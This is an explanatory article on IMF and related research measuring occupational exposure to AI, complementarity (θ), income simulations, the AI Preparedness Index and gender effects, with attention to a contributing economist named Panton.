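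AI agents, which carry out long series of tasks with little supervision, are a reason to use a weight below 1 in late 2026. But a single weight assumes that agents weaken every protection equally, which they probably don't. An agent that can plan and complete office work weakens the protection that comes from unstructured tasks and long training, but it is much less able to replace someone who has to be physically present or legally responsible. In the team's own analysis, economists' θ comes mainly from communication, skills and non-routine work, while surgeons' and pilots' θ comes mainly from criticality, responsibility and physical conditions. Economists would therefore lose their protection first. If long training stops protecting people, the better guide is the test that left out the skills group, in which the most exposed jobs were the less shielded ones.

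Early evidence supports the basic distinction between helping and replacing workers. Gmyrek and colleagues cite research showing that demand for writers and translators collapsed after the launch of ChatGPT, while demand rose only for work that AI complements or hardly affects. They also cite an American study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 percent relative to less exposed workers their age. That result fits the 2023 paper's finding that young people in high-exposure jobs are less likely than older ones to be in well-shielded occupations. But it doesn't test θ, which ranks jobs by working conditions and training, not by the tasks AI can do.

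### A Swedish study of the gender wage gap

Other economists have already used θ. In *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality*, Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues (2026) studied how AI might change the pay gap between men and women, given the jobs that each already held. They combined θ with a later version of the Felten index, designed for language models, and with Swedish wage records from 2021 covering about 2.5 million workers. They thank Panton and his four co-authors for sharing the data behind θ.

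θ decided who gained and who lost. Workers in occupations above a chosen cutoff got a raise and those below it took a cut. The change was largest in the most exposed occupation, at 3 percent a year for five years, and smaller elsewhere in proportion to exposure. Since nobody knows where the right cutoff is, Gardberg and colleagues tried the full range:

| Workers whose wages fall | Change in the gender wage gap |
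|---|---|
| None | narrows by about 17 percent |
| The least shielded tenth | narrows by about 2 percent |
| The less shielded half | widens by about 7 percent |
| All | widens by about 20 percent |

Women have more to gain or lose because they more often work in jobs exposed to AI. The gender wage gap widened at most of the cutoffs tested. The economists conclude that even modest wage losses in a small share of occupations would widen it, but their result for the least shielded tenth of occupations doesn't support so strong a conclusion.

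The study assumes that low θ scores mean wage cuts and high scores mean raises, so it shows how θ can be used without testing whether it predicts wage changes. The economists call their results illustrative calculations, not predictions. They keep everyone in the same occupation and hold both scores fixed, and they warn that the job descriptions and expert ratings behind the scores predate the large generative models that spread after 2021.

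## The 2024 note and later work: country readiness, incomes and women's jobs

The 2023 working paper's five authors also wrote the IMF's January 2024 staff discussion note, *Gen-AI*, with Florence Jaumotte, Giovanni Melina and Emma Rockall. *Gen-AI* extended the exposure estimates from six countries to most of the world. It added a study of how workers move between jobs, a simulation of how AI could affect incomes, and an index of how ready each country is to adopt AI.

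Panton is listed fifth of eight authors, but the names are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed. The references give a better indication. He is the second author of the 2023 paper behind the exposure estimates, but he did not co-write the papers that Cazzaniga and colleagues credit for the simulation's model (Rockall, Pizzinelli and Tavares) and the method for studying job moves (Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli, Rockall and Tavares).

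The readiness index is not based on a separate paper, and is the part of the 2024 note closest to Panton's other research. It deals with which reforms a country should make first, and VoxDev's author note lists "the design and sequencing of structural reforms" among his subjects. He may well have worked on the index, but Jaumotte had also studied structural reform, and Melina wrote the IMF's later article about the index, so either could have led that part.

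### Where the 40 percent comes from

The note's best-known figure is that almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. The team used employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO) that sort workers into 72 occupation groups. They counted a group as highly exposed if its AIOE was above the median, and split the exposed groups into high and low complementarity at the median θ. They then added up the workers in each category and averaged across countries, weighting each country by its working-age population. The main text mentions 142 countries, but the annex lists 125 for this calculation.

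| Share of employment (percent) | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Total high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Emerging markets | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 26 |

Pizzinelli and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a relative index can't give a headline count of exposed workers, but treating every occupation above the median as exposed produces one anyway. Suppose there are only ten occupations, ranked by exposure, and the top five count as exposed. If 60 of every 100 workers in a rich country have one of those five jobs, the country's exposure is 60 percent. A poor country where most people farm might score 26 percent. If the team had counted only the top three occupations, both figures would be lower, although nothing about AI or the jobs would have changed.

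The "almost 40 percent" figure is the share of the world's workers who are in the more exposed half of occupations. It is good enough for comparing countries, but it isn't an estimate of how many jobs AI will change. The income simulation in the same note uses a stricter cutoff, counting only jobs in the top 30 percent of exposure scores, to make the results comparable with earlier automation.

The note repeats in its main text that the scores are relative, but its executive summary omits this warning. Melina (2024) went further in a later IMF piece, *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, writing that AI could endanger 33 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 24 percent in emerging ones and 18 percent in low-income countries. These are the shares of jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, so they too depend on where the team set the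 cutoffs.

The claim that about half of the exposed jobs in rich countries could benefit from AI is also weaker than it sounds. Exposure and θ are only slightly correlated, so splitting both at the median tends to divide the exposed occupations about evenly, whatever AI can do. The differences between country groups are more informative. In the note, 45 percent of exposed workers in advanced economies are in the better-shielded jobs, compared with 40 percent in emerging markets and 31 percent in low-income countries. Poorer countries have a smaller share of workers exposed, but a larger share of those exposed are at risk of replacement.

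The world figures are also rougher than the 2023 results because they use 72 occupation groups instead of more than 400. The same group can cover quite different work in different countries, and the later research on tasks in poorer countries is a stronger objection to these figures. The results can also change with the exposure index. Using the mix of occupations, Gmyrek and colleagues found that developing economies had less exposure to automation than advanced ones but comparable potential for AI to assist workers. In the IMF note, by contrast, the share of jobs that AI might assist is more than three times as high in advanced economies as in low-income countries.

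### Who moves to safer jobs

Exposure figures describe the jobs people hold now, but workers can change occupations. The team studied past switches in the UK and Brazil, where labor force surveys interview the same households for five quarters in a row. They counted a switch whenever a worker reported a new occupation, whether or not the employer also changed.

In an average year, 43.7 percent of Brazilian graduates and 29.8 percent of British ones changed occupation, compared with 38 and 27 percent of workers without degrees. Some of these switches may reflect differences in how interviewers recorded the same job. More than a third of graduates who left exposed jobs with low complementarity went to jobs with high complementarity. Workers without degrees made that move less often. Workers aged 55 and over who lost their jobs were less likely than younger ones to be working again a year later.

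In both countries, workers who moved into exposed jobs with high complementarity tended to earn more. In Brazil, those who left exposed jobs for ones with little exposure tended to take an hourly pay cut. In a follow-up without Panton, *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility*, Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2024) found that Brazilians without degrees were much more likely than graduates to make this move.

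These figures come from labor markets that AI had barely touched, so they shouldn't be read as a forecast. If AI reduced the demand for clerks, many people would be looking for better-shielded jobs at the same time. The team also notes that young graduates often start in poorly shielded jobs and move to better-shielded ones in their 20s and 30s. If those first jobs disappear, new graduates may lose that route. The fall in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations fits this concern, although it doesn't show that fewer of them will reach senior jobs later.

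### The income simulation

The team next used a model of the British economy to study how AI might change incomes and inequality. In the model, AI affects wages in three ways. It takes over some tasks, which lowers the demand for labor. It shifts demand toward occupations with high complementarity. And it can make the economy more productive, which raises the demand for all workers. AI also increases the return on capital, which mostly benefits high earners because they own most of the assets.

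The team assumed that labor's share of national income would fall by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in the UK between 1980 and 2014. They attribute that earlier fall mainly to automation, but also to trade, weaker unions and higher profit margins, so the assumption may be too large for AI alone. They then compared three scenarios, each with the same loss of tasks to AI:

| Scenario | Change in output | Change in total income | Wage inequality |
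|---|---|---|---|
| AI only mildly raises demand for high-complementarity jobs | almost +10% | top earners gain, through capital income | falls |
| AI strongly raises demand for those jobs | about +10% | from −2% for low earners to almost +8% at the top | rises |
| The same, with a large gain in productivity | +16% | from +2% for low earners to almost +14% at the top | rises |

Wage inequality falls in the first scenario because high earners are more exposed to AI and lose more of their tasks. In the second, demand for their remaining tasks rises enough that most of them gain overall, partly at the expense of lower-paid workers. Only the third scenario raises everyone's income. Wealth inequality rises in all three, and interest rates go up by almost 0.4 percentage points.

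The 16 percent gain in output follows almost directly from an assumption. The team set the third scenario to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to workers' productivity growth for ten years, which compounds to about 16 percent. Since the model holds the supply of labor fixed, output rises by the same proportion. The team described 1.5 points as the low end of estimates from studies of individual firms, but gains in a few firms may not spread through a whole economy. In *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, a review for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by central banks, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that AI adds between 0.07 and 0.9 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the output gained from the same labor and capital. These estimates aren't directly comparable with output per worker, but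 they show how far economists disagree.

The results on inequality depend heavily on θ. The team ran two further scenarios to separate the effects of task loss and complementarity. Inequality rose when all workers lost tasks equally but high earners had more complementarity, and it fell when high earners lost more tasks and no one had any complementarity. The simulation therefore uses θ to identify the workers who gain from AI, although θ mostly measures obstacles to replacing them.

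The model also assumes that countries adopt AI as fully as they can and that governments leave taxes and benefits unchanged. It helps explain why AI could either widen or narrow wage gaps, and why owners of capital do well in both cases. It can't show which scenario is most likely, and the note doesn't assign them probabilities.

### The AI Preparedness Index

The AI Preparedness Index is probably the part of the note that other economists have found easiest to reuse. It combines existing statistics from bodies such as the World Bank and the World Economic Forum into four groups:

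- digital infrastructure
- human capital and labor market policies, which include digital skills, retraining and social safety nets
- innovation and economic integration, which include research, trade and foreign investment
- regulation and ethics, which cover how well laws adapt to digital business and how effective the government is

Each indicator gets a score between 0 for the lowest country and 1 for the highest:

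score = (x − xmin) / (xmax − xmin)

If the share of people online ranged from 20 to 100 percent, for example, a country with 60 percent would score 0.5. The team averaged the indicators within each group and then averaged the four groups. A country with group scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 would have an index of 0.65.

A simple average lets a country offset weakness in one group with strength in another. This is hard to reconcile with the team's own argument that digital networks are of limited use without workers who have the skills to use them. They also combined the indicators using principal component analysis and got almost identical results. But that method adds the groups together too, so strength in one can still offset weakness in another.

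The team compared the index with exposure in 125 countries: 32 advanced economies, 56 emerging markets and 37 low-income countries. Richer countries were generally both more exposed and better prepared, with the UK and the US high on both measures. Low-income countries were less exposed but poorly prepared in all four groups. Scores varied a lot within each income level, so income is only a rough guide to a country's score.

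The team had no good record of AI adoption to check the index against, so they compared the index's parts with the share of workers employed in information and communications. In advanced economies, regulation correlated most strongly with this share, followed by innovation. In low-income countries, infrastructure and human capital correlated strongly with it. This is weak support for the index, since a large digital sector may cause good networks and skills as well as result from them.

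Cazzaniga and colleagues base the note's policy advice partly on these correlations. They recommend that advanced economies and the better-prepared emerging markets concentrate on innovation and rules for AI. Less prepared countries should first invest in digital infrastructure and skills, choosing projects with high returns because their budgets are small. All countries should have safety nets and retraining for workers who lose their jobs. Most of this advice would be sensible even if the index were wrong, especially in countries where many people still lack reliable internet.

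Economists disagree about how much time poorer countries have to prepare. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* predicts smaller and slower effects in many of them, particularly where electricity or internet access is limited. The ILO, describing its joint research with the World Bank, warns that disruption may reach developing economies before the productivity gains do. Both could be right if the early effects are small but mostly harmful. The 2024 note gave call centers in emerging markets as an example of work that AI might replace, and Gambacorta and colleagues report early signs of harm to call centers and outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines.

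### Later use of the index

By June 2024 the IMF had turned the index into an online dashboard covering 174 economies, according to Melina. Researchers have since used the index in estimates of economic growth. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describes a 2025 study by Cerutti and co-authors that combined AI exposure with measures of preparedness and access to estimate productivity gains in different country groups.

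The BIS review makes the clearest central-bank use of the index. Gambacorta and colleagues report that a standardized increase in the index would raise growth by an average of 0.6 percentage points in advanced economies and 0.45 points in emerging ones. They also describe a longer-run simulation in which AI adds 0.5 percent a year to US productivity for a decade, and GDP rises by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. If countries close half their preparedness gap with the US, the difference falls to less than 1 point.

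The longer-run simulation uses the index as an input, so its results can't confirm that the index measures readiness correctly. The review reflects its authors' views, not necessarily those of the BIS. Still, the review's use of the index is good evidence that the 2024 note has influenced economists outside the IMF.

### Low-paid women who leave work

The team of five returned to gender in *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025), a short paper for the American Economic Association's *Papers and Proceedings*. Panton is again the second author, in an order that isn't alphabetical. The team studied six economies at different income levels and confirmed that in most of them a larger share of women than of men work in exposed occupations.

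Among workers in jobs with a higher risk of replacement, the lowest-paid women more often left the labor force, meaning that they neither had a job nor were looking for one. The economists conclude that AI could be a particular threat to low-earning women. This new result adds to the 2024 note, which left gender out of its discussion of job moves because the main patterns for each education level held for both men and women.

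The finding is about who was already leaving work, so it doesn't show that AI pushed anyone out. Low-paid women may leave for reasons that have little to do with technology, such as the cost of childcare, and they may later return. The finding may also cover fewer than six countries, because in 2024 the team could follow individual workers only in the British and Brazilian surveys. It still matters for policy because a woman who stops looking for work doesn't appear in the unemployment figures and may miss retraining offered to the unemployed. It also covers women who leave work, whom Gardberg and colleagues left out of their Swedish estimates of the gender wage gap because those estimates kept everyone in the same job.

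### Public reception and Panton's own voice

The White House citation is the most prominent official recognition of Panton's AI work. Verity News links to the January 2024 note, not the 2023 working paper, as the cited research, but doesn't say which of the note's findings President Biden's advisers used or for what purpose.

Panton told Verity News that he was glad to have contributed to global economic policy, but the article includes no comment from him on AI. His co-authors gave at least some of the note's public presentations, Jaumotte in March 2024 and Melina in a webinar the same year.

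"How will AI impact jobs in emerging and developing economies?", published on VoxDev on March 20, 2025, is the closest source for views that Panton has put to a general audience. VoxDev lists its authors as Marina M. Tavares, Carlo Pizzinelli, Panton, Mauro Cazzaniga and Longji Li, the same five who wrote the 2023 paper. The article opens with the hope that generative AI will raise productivity and the fear that it will displace workers on a large scale. Because it has five authors, it is better evidence of what Panton was willing to sign than of his individual opinions. He seems to have published nothing new on AI in 2026.
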